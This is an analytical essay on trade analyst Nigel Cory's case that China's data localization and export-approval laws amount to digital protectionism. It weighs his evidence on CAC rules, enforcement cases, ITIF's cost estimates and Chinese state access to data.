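# Nigel Cory on China's data laws, digital protectionism and the US response

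## Cory's argument about digital protectionism

Nigel Cory is a trade and technology policy analyst who works on government rules for cross-border data. He argues that China gains an advantage over the United States in digital markets and artificial intelligence by restricting data leaving the country, sheltering its own technology companies from foreign rivals and keeping wide state access to data.

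A cross-border data flow is the movement of data from one country to another, such as when a Chinese branch sends customer records to its head office abroad. Data localization is a legal requirement, or practical pressure, to store or process data inside a country. Companies that sell software or cloud computing internationally depend on cross-border data flows, as do manufacturers that run factories in several countries from one set of systems. Governments restrict these flows for reasons that include privacy, policing, censorship and building up local industry, and much of Cory's argument depends on which reason lies behind a given law.

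Cory came to the subject from trade diplomacy. He spent eight years in Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, where he worked on the G20 and the Doha Round of world trade talks and was posted to Malaysia and Afghanistan, according to the author note in *Perspectives on the Global Economic Order in 2019* (2019), a collection from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. After a research post at CSIS, he joined the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, as associate director for trade policy. His author page at the Center for Data Innovation lists him as currently a director at Crowell Global Advisors, a consultancy, and a non-resident fellow at the National Bureau of Asian Research (NBR), a research institute. His biography on file with the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2026), which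 advises Congress on China, also mentions research for international bodies such as the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC).

American technology companies have a direct interest in Cory's conclusions. He wants Washington to press other governments for access on behalf of US cloud and software providers, and his examples of companies harmed are Google, Amazon and Microsoft. In his best-known quantitative work, *How Barriers to Cross-Border Data Flows Are Spreading Globally, What They Cost*, Cory and Dascoli (2021) thanked the IT Industry Council, a trade association of technology companies, for part of their funding. None of this refutes his argument, but it is a reason to look closely at how he and ITIF arrived at their numbers.

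### Protectionism and mercantilism

In testimony to the trade subcommittee of the House Ways and Means Committee in January, Cory (2026) defined digital protectionism as the use of domestic laws, regulations or administrative practices to restrict or discriminate against cross-border data flows and digital goods and services. The aim may be "to advantage domestic firms or increase governmental control over digital activity." Because it includes government control, this definition is broader than ordinary protectionism, which means sheltering local producers from foreign competition. It covers a censorship rule with no commercial purpose, so Cory calling a Chinese measure protectionist does not necessarily mean that Beijing wrote it to help Chinese companies.

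Governments do not agree on what digital protectionism means. Aaronson (2018) argued that countries would struggle to write international rules against it without shared norms and definitions, and observed that the US, the EU and Canada apply the label to other countries' policies.

While at ITIF, Cory also used the term mercantilism, which adds a claim about exports. ITIF's *The Worst Innovation Mercantilist Policies of 2017* (2018) defines "innovation mercantilism" as a strategy of trade-distorting policies that favor local technology firms, either by replacing foreign products at home or by unfairly promoting exports. The term is ITIF's own, and the institute's president, Robert Atkinson (2024), introduced it to a House committee as "what we at ITIF call" China's campaign. Cory put both terms in the title of his next annual list, ITIF's *The Ten Worst Digital Protectionism and Innovation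 Mercantilist Policies of 2018* (2019). He used the idea most fully a year later in *Why and How to Mount a Strong, Trilateral Response*, where Cory and Atkinson (2020) described a formula that China had first used to win low-cost manufacturing and was now applying to advanced industries from aerospace to AI.

Cory uses the word "mercantilism" less in other work. His essay in the CSIS collection contrasts "digital protectionism" with "digital free trade," and "mercantilism" appears only in the titles of works cited in its footnotes. His January 2026 testimony does not use the word. His argument has changed less than his wording, since he still describes China as closing its home market while its companies expand abroad. The word has drawn criticism. The Internet Governance Project's *Why We Need to Start Talking About Neo-Mercantilism* (2021) remarked that American policy analysts are fond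 of calling China mercantilist. It used "digital neo-mercantilism" for a pattern in how the United States and China deal with each other.

Cory suspects localization laws in particular for legal and technical reasons. He and Dascoli argued that a company cannot escape a country's laws by sending data abroad, because it stays under that country's jurisdiction as long as it does business in the country. They also argued that security depends on controls such as encryption and hardly at all on where the server is. If they are right, local storage does little for privacy or security, and another motive probably explains the rule. Their argument is harder to apply to policing. Police who need evidence from abroad often have to go through mutual legal assistance treaties, and Cory and Dascoli themselves say the US government can take up to ten months to complete a request. A government that demands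 local storage in response has a real complaint, even though it may have chosen a bad remedy.

### From scale to research spending

The economic argument starts from the fact that software is expensive to develop but cheap to copy, so the average cost per customer falls as the number of customers grows. A hypothetical product that costs $100 million to develop and $1 per user to run has an average cost of $2 per user with 100 million users and $3 with 50 million. Losing a large foreign market therefore hurts a software company more than a business whose costs rise and fall with its output.

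Cory argues that barriers shrink the market and add fixed compliance costs in each country, so they work like "a tax on scale." The fixed costs hurt small exporters most because they have fewer sales to spread them over. Lower expected returns leave less private capital for research and development (R&D), which weakens the next generation of products. Apart from their effect on revenue, he argues, barriers also limit what companies can learn from their users. Companies improve AI and other data-heavy products by learning from many users, and laws that split data by country leave them with smaller and less varied datasets.

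The first steps of the argument are standard economics. The step from revenue to research is weaker, because companies can also pay extra revenue out to shareholders, and Cory gives total research spending but no evidence on how research budgets respond to market access. In a passage about technology companies, he reports that "the sector" funded $672.9 billion of research in 2022, or 76 percent of the US total. A share that large must cover all American business, including drug and car makers. His figure for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Apple and Microsoft is more informative. They spent $229 billion on R&D in the twelve months to April 2024, which shows how much research depends on a few companies with global sales, but also that several of them could spend heavily while largely shut out of China.

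### The Great Firewall and the closed cloud market

Cory applies this reasoning most fully to China. The Great Firewall blocks foreign websites and services for users in China. Cory (2020) told a Senate trade subcommittee that one way it does this is through China's name servers, which match website names to numerical addresses but fail to return the right address when a user requests a blocked site. He called this a rare case of a barrier that stops digital exports at the border. China blocked Facebook and YouTube in 2009, and Google withdrew its search engine in 2010. A block usually covers any new services the company launches, so a dispute over political content can also cut off email and cloud storage.

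The timing of the exclusion matters to Cory's case as much as the exclusion itself. American companies lost access while the Chinese internet economy was forming, and Chinese competitors gained a protected base from which to enter South America, Africa and the rest of Asia. Cory accepted that the main motive for censorship may be political and treated protection of local firms as an "added benefit" for the government. He also opposed American politicians who urged companies, on moral grounds, to stay out of China. He told the senators that Chinese users would face a censored internet either way, and that if American companies stayed out, the revenue would go to Baidu, the main Chinese search company.

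Cory said that exclusion from China had likely cost US industries hundreds of billions of dollars, but the losses he actually estimated are much smaller. By comparing market shares, ITIF put Google's lost search revenue at $32.5 billion from 2013 to 2019, and the combined loss of Amazon and Microsoft in rented computing infrastructure at $1.6 billion over 2017 and 2018. Google's loss averages about $4.6 billion a year, which equals roughly 2 percent of what the five large companies spent on R&D in the year to April 2024, although the Chinese market has grown since the period ITIF studied. Even that comparison assumes Google would have spent all the lost revenue on research. The method also assumes that American companies would have won a substantial share against local competition. Cory conceded that they might not have, and his own list of cases includes Amazon's Chinese marketplace, which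 closed in 2019 because it had few customers, not because anyone blocked it.

China restricts cloud computing mainly through licensing. It decides who may offer online data storage and processing, and it limits foreign companies' role in the market. Cory's April 2021 testimony to the U.S.-China Commission was about this market (Cory, 2021). According to the summary in ITIF's *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2021), American cloud providers lead the world but need revenue from foreign markets to pay for the research that keeps them ahead. Cory objects most to the lack of reciprocity, since Chinese cloud companies compete for customers in third countries while foreign companies face limits in China.

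### Counting barriers and estimating their cost

In their study, Cory and Luke Dascoli, then a research assistant at ITIF, tried to measure the problem worldwide by listing laws and regulations country by country. They found 67 localization measures in 35 countries in 2017 and 144 in 62 countries in 2021, with another 38 under consideration. China had the most, at 29, followed by India with 12. The list includes de facto localization, meaning rules that make transfers so costly or uncertain that companies keep data at home anyway. One entry is a fine of $8.5 million that Rwanda's telecommunications regulator imposed on the operator MTN for holding Rwandan customers' data in Uganda. The total depends on judgments about what amounts to localization, and a narrow rule on company accounts counts as much as a ban covering all personal data.

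To estimate the economic cost, Cory and Dascoli scored each country's restrictiveness over time on a scale from 0 to 6, using the Product Market Regulation indicators of the OECD, the organization of mostly rich economies. For years before 2018, the score averages two indicators, administrative barriers to startups and regulatory opacity. For 2018, it averages five others, including the complexity of regulatory procedures and barriers in service sectors. These indicators measure how a country regulates business in general. They may correlate with restrictions on data, but a country could score badly on all of them and still let data move freely.

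The authors then multiplied each country's score by the data intensity of each industry, which they took from American software spending per worker, and estimated an equation of this form:

ln(Y) = φ + θ × (restrictiveness × data intensity) + country-year effects + industry-year effects + error

Y is an industry's output, productivity or price level, φ is a constant, and θ is the effect to be estimated. The restrictiveness score comes from the previous year, so that the rule precedes the outcome. The sample covers 28 developed countries but not China, to which the results were later applied.

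| Outcome | Change for a one-point rise in the score | p-value | Estimate for China, 2013–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross output | −7% | 0.00005 | −1.7% |
| Productivity | −2.9% | 0.0009 | −0.7% |
| Prices | +1.5% | 0.063 | +0.4% |

The price result is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The study presents the first row as a fall in trade, but gross output measures everything an industry produces, not only what it exports.

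Establishing causation is the larger difficulty. The lag and the fixed effects remove some rival explanations, such as a recession that hits every industry in one country. But the country-year effects also absorb any effect of restrictions that is the same across a country's industries. θ can therefore show only whether data-heavy industries do worse relative to other industries where the score is higher, which is a narrower finding than a loss for the whole economy. Because the score also reflects general red tape, that could be the cause instead. The figures for China need still more caution, because its rise from 3.88 to 4.13 compares two differently built scores, and across countries the 2013 and 2018 scores correlate at only about 0.5. The authors called the exercise indicative. They considered a more direct OECD measure, the Digital Services Trade Restrictiveness Index, and expected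 it to become the best measure eventually, but in 2021 it covered too few years and varied too little for their purpose.

Taken at face value, the estimates are also hard to reconcile with the claim that China gains from its restrictions. ITIF's press release for the study, ITIF (2021), included the remark that Beijing was "unwittingly throwing sand in the gears" of its plan to dominate future industries. The estimates and the claim could both be right if protected internet companies profit while the Chinese businesses that buy digital services pay more for worse ones. In that case, the model cannot be used to determine whether the country as a whole gains.

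Atkinson (2024) cited the 2021 totals to the Ways and Means Committee in September 2024, and Cory repeated them in January 2026. Cory added a newer count by the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, of 248 digital trade barriers in the Asia-Pacific in 2025, with 174 enacted and 74 in development. That count covers digital barriers of every kind, so it does not extend the 2021 series.

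### How restrictions spread

Cory argues that digital protectionism is growing because governments copy one another. In a 2019 press release, he said that more countries were following "China's model of digital protectionism" (ITIF, 2019). By January 2026 he was calling protectionism contagious and saying that the European Union had done at least as much as China to spread it. He describes a "copy-and-ratchet" dynamic, in which the EU adopts an interventionist law and other governments copy it, often in a stricter form. His examples include the EU's rules for large online platforms, its AI Act, digital services taxes and "sovereign cloud" schemes that favor European providers. China contributes by regulating new technologies early, which gives other governments, especially authoritarian ones, a text to work from. In his April testimony to the U.S.-China Commission, Cory (2026) added that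 China's model can also spread through its companies' market dominance, without any deliberate effort to export it.

Some in Washington rank Europe lower among the offenders. Participants in a Council on Foreign Relations workshop on digital protectionism largely agreed that Europe was more an irritant than a major threat, and that it could help the United States push back against China.

A rise in the number of localization measures doesn't by itself show that governments are copying one another, because they may be reacting separately to the same event. Cory and Dascoli, for example, traced the first major wave of localization proposals to Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance. Kenya offers evidence both for and against imitation. In his list for 2018, Cory accused the country of blindly following the EU on privacy, and its draft law of that year did require companies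 to keep a copy of personal data on a server in Kenya. Legislators left the explicit localization provisions out of the act they passed in 2019. Two years later, draft regulations under the act again required local storage, this time for data that companies process for a "public good," a category that included electronic payments and some health and school records.

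## China's three data laws and the approval of data exports

China's controls on data exports come from three laws. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, covers the security of networks and the organizations that run them. Its original Article 37 required operators of "critical information infrastructure," such as power grids, banks and telephone networks, to keep personal information and important data in China and to undergo a security assessment before sending either abroad. The Data Security Law of 2021 covers all kinds of data. It introduced a national system for grading data by sensitivity, extended the export controls on important data beyond critical infrastructure, and limited what anyone in China may give to foreign courts and police. The Personal Information Protection Law, also in force since 2021, covers information about individuals. Companies must have a clear purpose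 for collecting this information, collect only what they need for that purpose and, with some exceptions, use one of three official routes to send it abroad.

Each law added to the powers of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). As Cory said in his April 2026 testimony, the Cybersecurity Law made the CAC responsible for coordinating cybersecurity regulation across the government. The Data Security Law gave it authority over exports of important data, and the Personal Information Protection Law put it in charge of supervising privacy. The CAC is both a state agency and an organ of the Communist Party, and Xi Jinping chairs the commission that governs it. Cory argues that outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a decision reflects regulatory policy or party direction.

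Much of Cory's case against the system depends on the category of important data. In April 2025 the CAC published answers to common questions about data exports, which SESEC, a European standards project in China, translated in *Part 2—Q&A on China's Data Export Security Management Policies*. Regulations in force since January 2025 define important data as data that could directly threaten national security, the economy, social order or public health if compromised. Data may qualify because of the field, group or region it concerns, or because it is especially precise or extensive. Because the test is what would happen if the data leaked, a company cannot always tell from a file's contents whether the file qualifies. Regulators for cars, finance and telecommunications have published criteria for their own sectors, according to *China's New CBDT Regime*, a review by the law firm Morrison Foerster.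 Cory adds that guidelines for manufacturing, in effect since April 2025, cover data on integrated circuits and key software.

### The three export routes and the 2024 exemptions

A company can export personal information by passing a security assessment, signing a standard contract or obtaining certification. The CAC carries out the security assessment, which the company requests through a provincial office. A favorable result lasts three years, and the CAC can extend it for three more. A standard contract binds the foreign recipient to terms drafted by Chinese regulators, and the company files it with the authorities. A CAC-approved institution issues the certification. The CAC and China's market regulator issued detailed certification rules in October 2025, which took effect on January 1, 2026, and completed the three-route system. A company can export important data only by passing a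 security assessment.

The first detailed rules for assessments, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued in 2022, frustrated companies. *Moving Data, Moving Target* (Sacks, Zeng and Webster, 2024) describes long reporting cycles, extensive paperwork and long waits for results. The CAC eased the requirements in March 2024 with its *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (2024). Data from trade, transport, academic cooperation, manufacturing or marketing can now leave China without any of the three routes if it contains no personal information or important data. So can personal information that a company collected abroad and only processed in China. Personal information is also exempt when the transfer is truly necessary to carry out a contract with the person concerned, to manage staff across borders, or to protect someone's life, health or property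 in an emergency. Transfers of ordinary personal information on fewer than 100,000 people in a calendar year are exempt too, unless the sender operates critical infrastructure.

Suppose the Chinese branch of a foreign retailer, which does not operate critical infrastructure, sends its parent the names, phone numbers and purchase histories of its store customers so that head office can study demand. With 80,000 customers, the branch needs none of the three routes, but it must still inform customers, obtain their consent and assess the effect on their privacy. With 400,000, it must use either a standard contract or certification, whichever it prefers. Cory testified that certification is for smaller volumes than the standard contract, but Article 8 of the 2024 Provisions offers both for the same range. With 1.5 million customers, the branch needs a security assessment.

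Sensitive records, which include health records and bank account details, have no exemption for small transfers. A transfer covering fewer than 10,000 people requires a contract or certification, and a larger one requires an assessment. Important data requires an assessment regardless of the number of people.

| Customers since January 1 | Ordinary records | Sensitive records | Important data |
|---|---|---|---|
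| 80,000 | No route needed | Security assessment | Security assessment |
| 400,000 | Standard contract or certification | Security assessment | Security assessment |
| 1.5 million | Security assessment | Security assessment | Security assessment |

Before 2024, the retailer would have needed an assessment for 400,000 ordinary records, and the CAC would have counted transfers since the start of the previous year. The count is now annual, but it still creates a problem for a company that passes a threshold mid-year. According to a CAC briefing summarized in MLex's *Chinese regulator clarifies integration of outbound data transfers regimes* (2026), a company that exports data on more than one million people during the year must apply for an assessment, which also covers the data it has been sending under a contract or certification.

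The purpose of a transfer can matter more than its size. If the same 1.5 million people had ordered goods from the parent's foreign website, and the parent needed their addresses for shipping, the contract exemption, which has no upper limit, would apply. It would stop applying only if the authorities designated the records as important data. Sending records from Chinese stores for market research probably does not qualify, because the stores can complete their sales without sending anything abroad.

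The 2024 Provisions also let free trade zones draw up "negative lists" of data that still needs one of the three routes. Companies in a zone can export any other data without using one of these routes. Tianjin published the first list in May 2024. By June 2025, according to Cory, zones in Tianjin, Beijing, Hainan, Shanghai and Zhejiang had lists covering 17 sectors, and the CAC had confirmed that a list from one zone also applies in the others. Bird & Bird's *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection* (2025) recorded that Guangxi and Jiangsu later added their own. The lists must fit the national system for grading data, so a zone cannot ignore Beijing's view of what is sensitive.

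### How much discretion remains

Cory argues that the reforms did not change the basic structure of the system. Officials can still decide what counts as important data, sometimes after a company has begun exporting it, and can still judge whether a transfer is "necessary." He concludes that the changes "have not yet proven substantive or commercially significant," especially compared with other countries' rules. *The Case for U.S. Leadership on Global Data Governance* (Cory and Sinha, 2025) calls them "half-hearted steps."

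Cory argues that this discretion also discourages companies from attempting some transfers. Sacks and colleagues offer some support, having found that under the 2022 rules some organizations held data back "just in case" an official might later call it important. In *Data Localization vs. Data Governance*, a June 2022 talk in Beijing, Cory again treated slow and expensive transfers as a form of localization.

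The CAC says in its defense that it controls only important data and personal information and that everything else may flow freely. The text of the 2024 Provisions supports this and contradicts Cory's statement in Beijing that localization was the norm in China and free flow the exception, at least as a description of the current rules. But this still leaves a lot of data under the CAC's control. Almost everything a consumer business knows about its customers is personal information, and what counts as important data is the point in dispute.

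Article 2 of the 2024 Provisions seems open to two readings on important data. Companies must identify and declare it, yet they need not apply for an assessment unless the authorities have notified them or published a designation. In October 2024, Sacks and colleagues considered both readings possible and saw no official guidance that settled the matter. Cory quoted their judgment in April 2026, but by then the CAC had answered much of the question. According to Loeb & Loeb's *China's CAC Answers Questions on Cross-Border Data Transfer in April and May* (2025), the CAC will not penalize a company for failing to identify important data if no public standard exists and no authority has told the company to report it. Once told, the company has two months to apply for an assessment if it wants to keep exporting.

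Cory is right that officials can designate data after it has been exported, but a company that had no warning does not face a penalty for its past exports. The remaining risk is commercial, because a manufacturer might build a global system around data from its Chinese factory and then learn that exporting the data needs an approval it may not get. Keeping the data in China from the start avoids that risk, so cautious companies could still localize their data even without a legal ban on exports.

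Cory also said that no guidance specified who decides whether a transfer is necessary, or by what standard. This needs a similar correction, because the answers that SESEC translated do give a standard for security assessments. The CAC considers whether the transfer itself is necessary, whether it needs to cover so many people, and whether it needs each item of information. These criteria are general, and the CAC promised to refine them industry by industry. They also do not settle how much an official would defer to a company that judged its own transfer necessary and used an exemption without applying.

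The commercial value of the reforms depends on the company. Cory accepted that the higher threshold gave "meaningful relief" to small and medium-sized firms. Larger firms gain less from it because China has about 1.09 billion internet users, and a successful consumer business can easily pass one million customers. Sacks and colleagues warned that some of these companies might have to redesign their systems or withdraw business lines from China. Yet an airline or hotel group of any size can use the contract exemption for bookings. The companies at the center of Cory's wider argument, such as Google and Meta, benefit least, because the Great Firewall blocks their main consumer services in China and the easing of data export rules does not change that.

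In 2022, Cory also dismissed the free trade zones, arguing that digital services need broad market access and small zones cannot provide it. That objection would be weaker if a company could register in a zone and export data from customers anywhere in China. Sacks and colleagues thought Shanghai's and Pingtan's early lists of data that companies could export freely might allow this, but the zones had not yet made clear what a company must do to qualify.

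### Dior, Micron and the 2026 amendments

Cory's clearest example of enforcement is from September 2025, when Chinese authorities penalized Dior's Shanghai company for sending customers' personal information to its headquarters in France. He takes the case as proof that "the CAC's enforcement posture has sharpened considerably" and that enforcement now reaches foreign-owned companies directly.

The official notice supports only part of this. According to the translation in *China's regulator issues first-ever penalty against a European company*, a Geopolitechs newsletter post, the local police imposed the penalty under the Personal Information Protection Law, and a center under the Ministry of Public Security announced it. The police had begun investigating after a data breach. *Dior punished over unapproved transfer of Chinese customer data* (Wang, 2025) reported that Dior had found in May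 that outsiders had obtained some of its customer data. Investigators concluded that the company had used none of the three export routes, had not properly informed customers or obtained their separate consent, and had not encrypted or de-identified the data.

The notice named no fine, and the newsletter's author thought the penalty was most likely a warning. A few days earlier, a district office of the CAC in Guiyang had warned a Chinese company over irregular transfers, so enforcement was not aimed only at foreign companies. The Dior case shows that foreign companies cannot assume the export rules are not enforced. It is weak evidence that the law is vague, because investigators faulted the company for using none of the available routes, and European regulators also penalize companies for transferring personal data without a legal basis.

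The Micron case is better evidence of discretion, but it did not concern data exports. In March 2023 the CAC opened a cybersecurity review of Micron, an American memory chip maker, to examine whether its products threatened national security. Companies must file for such a review when they operate critical infrastructure and buy potentially sensitive network products, or when they hold data on more than one million users and seek to list their shares abroad. The review office can also start one itself. The CAC said Micron's products posed risks to critical infrastructure but, as Cory points out, never disclosed the specific facts behind that finding. A foreign supplier in Micron's position therefore has little to rebut, and other companies cannot learn from the case what to avoid.

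Cory reports that amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, raised fines for general violations fivefold to 500,000 yuan. For severe violations, a company can now be fined up to 10 million yuan ($1.4 million), have its operations suspended or lose its license. Suspension would hurt a large multinational far more than the fine. Individuals can be fined up to 1 million yuan. The higher fines matter less for exports of personal information, because the Personal Information Protection Law has allowed fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of annual turnover since 2021.

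The law's wider reach abroad may prove more important. It previously targeted foreign activities that harmed China's critical infrastructure, and enforcement required proof of serious consequences. Conventus Law explains that the revised Article 77 imposes liability for any activity that endangers China's cybersecurity, with measures such as asset freezes where the harm is serious. Cory warns that this could cover foreign cloud and software companies that process China-related data anywhere in the world. The broad language allows that reading, but the article does not make handling such data an offense in itself. Officials would still have to say that the activity endangered cybersecurity, though the Micron review suggests they might have to explain very little.

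While the CAC has relaxed approvals for exports, the authorities have added checks on companies inside China. Since May 2025, companies that process the personal information of more than ten million people have had to audit their compliance every two years. Holders of important data must carry out yearly risk assessments. CMS's *China Releases Measures for Network Data Security Risk Assessment* (2026) describes the detailed rules for these assessments, which took effect in August 2026. Regulators also still check transfers that no longer need a CAC assessment. According to a review of recent enforcement published by Mondaq, they examine, among other things, whether a company used one of the three routes and whether it assessed the effect on privacy beforehand.

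### Approval figures and the case for real relaxation

Chik reported in the *South China Morning Post* that, by the CAC's own figures, it approved more than 90 percent of data exports in 2024. Most of the failures were by companies that had not obtained the consent the law required, and only a few involved exports of important data that officials did not consider necessary enough. If so, most refusals were for breaking an ordinary privacy rule and had little to do with the vague categories that concern Cory.

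The results are less favorable for important data. By March 2025 the CAC had completed 298 assessments, 44 of which involved important data, and seven of those failed. The 44 applications covered 509 separate items of important data, and the CAC approved 325, or 64 percent. It is unclear from these totals whether the other 184 items all belonged to the seven failed applications or whether officials also cut items from applications that passed. Companies can export some important data, but an applicant has a substantial chance of having part of its request refused.

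These rates cover only companies that applied, so they leave out those that kept their data in China because an application seemed slow or risky, which is the behavior Cory's argument predicts. The number of assessments may be small because the exemptions freed most companies from applying, or because many companies stopped trying to export.

Several Chinese scholars cited by Sacks and colleagues saw the 2024 rules as a real change of direction. Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology described them as an effort to "rebalance" economic and security goals. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences linked them to the government's aim of matching high-standard international trade rules. Hong has long taken part in Chinese cyber policymaking, so he is not a detached observer, but foreign specialists saw a similar motive. Sacks and colleagues concluded that officials had come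 to believe "the data gates had closed too far." Geopolitechs' *Recent U.S. 'data decoupling' rules stirs public debate in China* likewise describes China as loosening its data export rules to support growth while the United States tightens its own.

China's proposed loosening of health data rules is selective. The Atlantic Council's *Balancing openness and control* (2026) describes draft reforms that would ease cooperation on lower-risk clinical and biomedical data while regulators keep tight control of genomic data. The reforms could therefore help a drug company running an ordinary clinical trial but not one building a global genetic database. The paper still finds that uncertainty is a defining feature of the system.

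### Cory's appeal to China's own interest

Cory has also argued that open rules would be good for China. Atkinson and Cory (2021) argued in their book chapter *Cross-Border Data Policy* that companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent had grown so large that they increasingly needed open data flows and foreign markets themselves. They added that if China kept its restrictions, other countries would write new digital rules without it. A year later, Cory warned his Beijing audience that other governments would increasingly target Chinese companies going abroad because their own companies lacked similar access to China.

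This is hard to reconcile with Cory's claim that China gains an advantage from its restrictions, as are his estimates of their economic cost. Both can be true if protection helped Chinese internet companies while they were young and became a burden once they needed customers abroad. If so, China has already used up part of the advantage Cory describes to Congress, and Beijing has its own reasons to open further without American pressure.

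In a talk in Beijing, Cory objected to government approval of routine transfers, pointing out that consumer trade cannot happen unless names, addresses and payment details cross borders. Less than two years later, as part of the 2024 reforms, the CAC exempted transfers necessary for cross-border shopping, delivery and payment. Nothing indicates that his talk influenced the decision, but the change went in the direction he said China's interests required. It still fell short of the binding international commitment he wanted, because the CAC can rewrite its own provisions. Shanghai made its first list valid for only one year.

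Atkinson and Cory also suggested a compromise that China has not adopted as a general rule. They wrote that if the government wanted access to data, it could require companies to keep a copy in China but still let them send the data abroad. Kenya, which Cory had put on his list for 2018, drafted a similar rule that year. The proposal would remove much of the harm to trade, since a foreign parent company could still run its business from one system. It would not limit what Chinese officials could obtain from the copy kept in China.

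## Chinese state access, platforms abroad and data for AI

Chinese officials can access data that companies keep in China, and Cory argues that they can also access much of what Chinese companies hold abroad. In his April 2026 testimony, he said Beijing's strategy appeared to be "control the outflow, expand the inflow." China's data export rules control the outflow. To support the claim about inflow, Cory has to show that Chinese law lets the state obtain data gathered abroad, and that such data actually reaches the state or helps Chinese AI.

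### What the statutes require

Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) obliges every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law," and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14, as Du and Yu (2020) summarize it in English, lets an intelligence agency require "necessary support, assistance or cooperation" from any of them. Under Article 28, people who obstruct intelligence work face up to fifteen days' detention, or more if they commit a crime. The article does not define obstruction, so a company cannot be sure it is safe to decline a request. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, called the law's obligations "ill-defined and open-ended."

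Article 35 of China's Data Security Law requires companies and individuals to cooperate when police or state security authorities obtain data to protect national security or investigate a crime, according to DigiChina's translation, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021). A company that refuses faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $70,000), and the managers responsible can also be fined.

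Cory bases his account of state access on Article 36 instead, but that article does not support it. Article 36 forbids organizations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or police without Beijing's approval. It gives Chinese officials no power to demand data from anyone, and it does not cover data stored abroad. The fines of up to 5 million yuan that he mentions are for companies that hand data to foreign authorities. Article 36 is good evidence for "control the outflow." Together with Article 35, it means that Chinese police can compel a company in Shanghai to produce records that a foreign court cannot get without Chinese consent. Other countries, including the United States, also channel such foreign requests through their own authorities.

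Cory also says the Data Security Law requires Chinese companies to hand over data generated overseas when the authorities ask. No article expressly requires this. Article 2 applies the law to data handling in mainland China. For activity elsewhere, it provides only for liability if the activity harms China's security, public interest or citizens.

His reading is still plausible. Suppose a Chinese-owned shopping app stores its Indonesian customers' records in Jakarta, and Chinese state security officers ask the parent company in Hangzhou for one customer's purchases. Article 36 is irrelevant, and Indonesian privacy law may forbid the disclosure. But the parent's managers live in China, where the authorities can fine or detain them. If their engineers can open the Jakarta database from Hangzhou, storing the records in Indonesia does not protect the customer. The customer would be safer if only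 an independent Indonesian company could decrypt the records.

### Daum's objection and Cory's reply

Jeremy Daum of China Law Translate, a site that translates and explains Chinese legislation, reads Article 7 more narrowly. According to Cory, Daum thinks it is far from clear that the drafters meant to make people take an active part in gathering information. Article 11 gives this reading some support because it directs the agencies to collect information about foreign-linked acts that endanger China's security and interests. On this reading, the duty to cooperate is closer to helping a counterespionage investigation than to spying. But Article 2 includes economic and social development among the national interests that intelligence serves, and the Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* also describes the agencies as supporting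 the state's economic and social interests. An official who wanted a company's commercial data could probably find a basis for the request in the law.

Cory grants that Daum may be right about the wording, but replies that China has no independent court that can limit state access to company data and no transparency rule that would let outsiders know when access occurs. Daum may agree about the practical result, since he titled his article *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why It Doesn't Matter*.

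The reply is persuasive, though Cory goes too far when he says the state faces no constraint equivalent to those on companies. Article 35 requires "strict approval procedures" before officials obtain data. The intelligence law forbids agents to exceed their powers or disclose trade secrets, and it lets anyone report abuses. But Cory is right about enforcement, because the approvals come from within the state and complaints go to "relevant authorities," so a company that thinks a request is unlawful has no independent body to complain to.

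The same weakness exposes foreign companies that operate in China. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC, 2023) warned that Chinese laws give the government wider grounds to access data held by American firms in China, and may compel their local Chinese employees to assist intelligence work. Arcesati writes in *Fragmenting data governance*, an article for the German think tank MERICS, that the Chinese Communist Party has pushed companies "from Apple to Ant Group" to share consumer data. Cory's contrast between Chinese and American companies is therefore strongest for data held outside China, where an American company may have no Chinese staff or systems that Beijing can reach.

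### Chinese platforms in Southeast Asia

Cory treats Southeast Asia as the most revealing place to compare the two because local privacy regulators are weak. Citing the consultancy Bain, he reports that Chinese platforms held about half of the e-commerce market across Indonesia, Thailand and the Philippines in 2024. Chinese companies have also built undersea cables, data centers and mobile networks in the region. He concludes that these companies could collect data from both the apps people use and the networks that carry the traffic.

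Chinese companies' share of sales shows that they know a great deal about Southeast Asian shoppers, but it doesn't show how much of that information leaves the region. The evidence on networks is also indirect. Cory quotes a CSIS report's inference that data on Chinese-controlled fiber "would presumably be shared with the Chinese government."

Cory (2026) raises concerns about cloud computing prices in his January testimony, *Maintaining American Innovation and Technology Leadership*, where he describes Chinese providers as offering "deep discounting (50-80 percent of U.S. providers)." This could mean that they charge 50 to 80 percent of American prices, or that they charge 50 to 80 percent less. He gives no source for the range. He attributes the low prices to state-backed financing, without separating its effect from that of lower costs or thinner margins. His point about dependence does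 not rely on subsidies, because a government that builds its systems on one company's cloud will find it expensive to leave, whatever the reason for the original price.

American cloud companies publish reports on the government requests they receive, and Cory says none of China's major platforms in the region do. TikTok, whose parent company is Chinese, has published counts of government requests for user data since 2019, so "none" is too strong. Even if every platform published reports, customers would learn little about Chinese intelligence requests, because Article 7 requires secrecy.

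He also lists the EU's privacy law among the restraints on American companies and says Chinese companies face nothing equivalent outside China. But the EU law binds any company that serves people in Europe, and Cory and Sinha cite a news report on Ireland's second investigation into TikTok's data transfers to China. European law does little to restrain how either group of companies treats a shopper in Manila. American companies still face lawsuits and press scrutiny at home, which Chinese companies mostly do not.

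Chinese and American companies differ most clearly over data localization. American providers oppose it because they serve many countries from shared systems, while Cory says Chinese companies have promoted it as a selling point. His evidence comes from 2018, when Alibaba Cloud's general manager in India called the government's localization plans "a big opportunity" and its president, Simon Hu, said that "Indian data should be stored in India." The company's hope of selling local data centers, which its American rivals would rather not build, explains these remarks well enough, and they don't show that it was trying to move Indian data to China.

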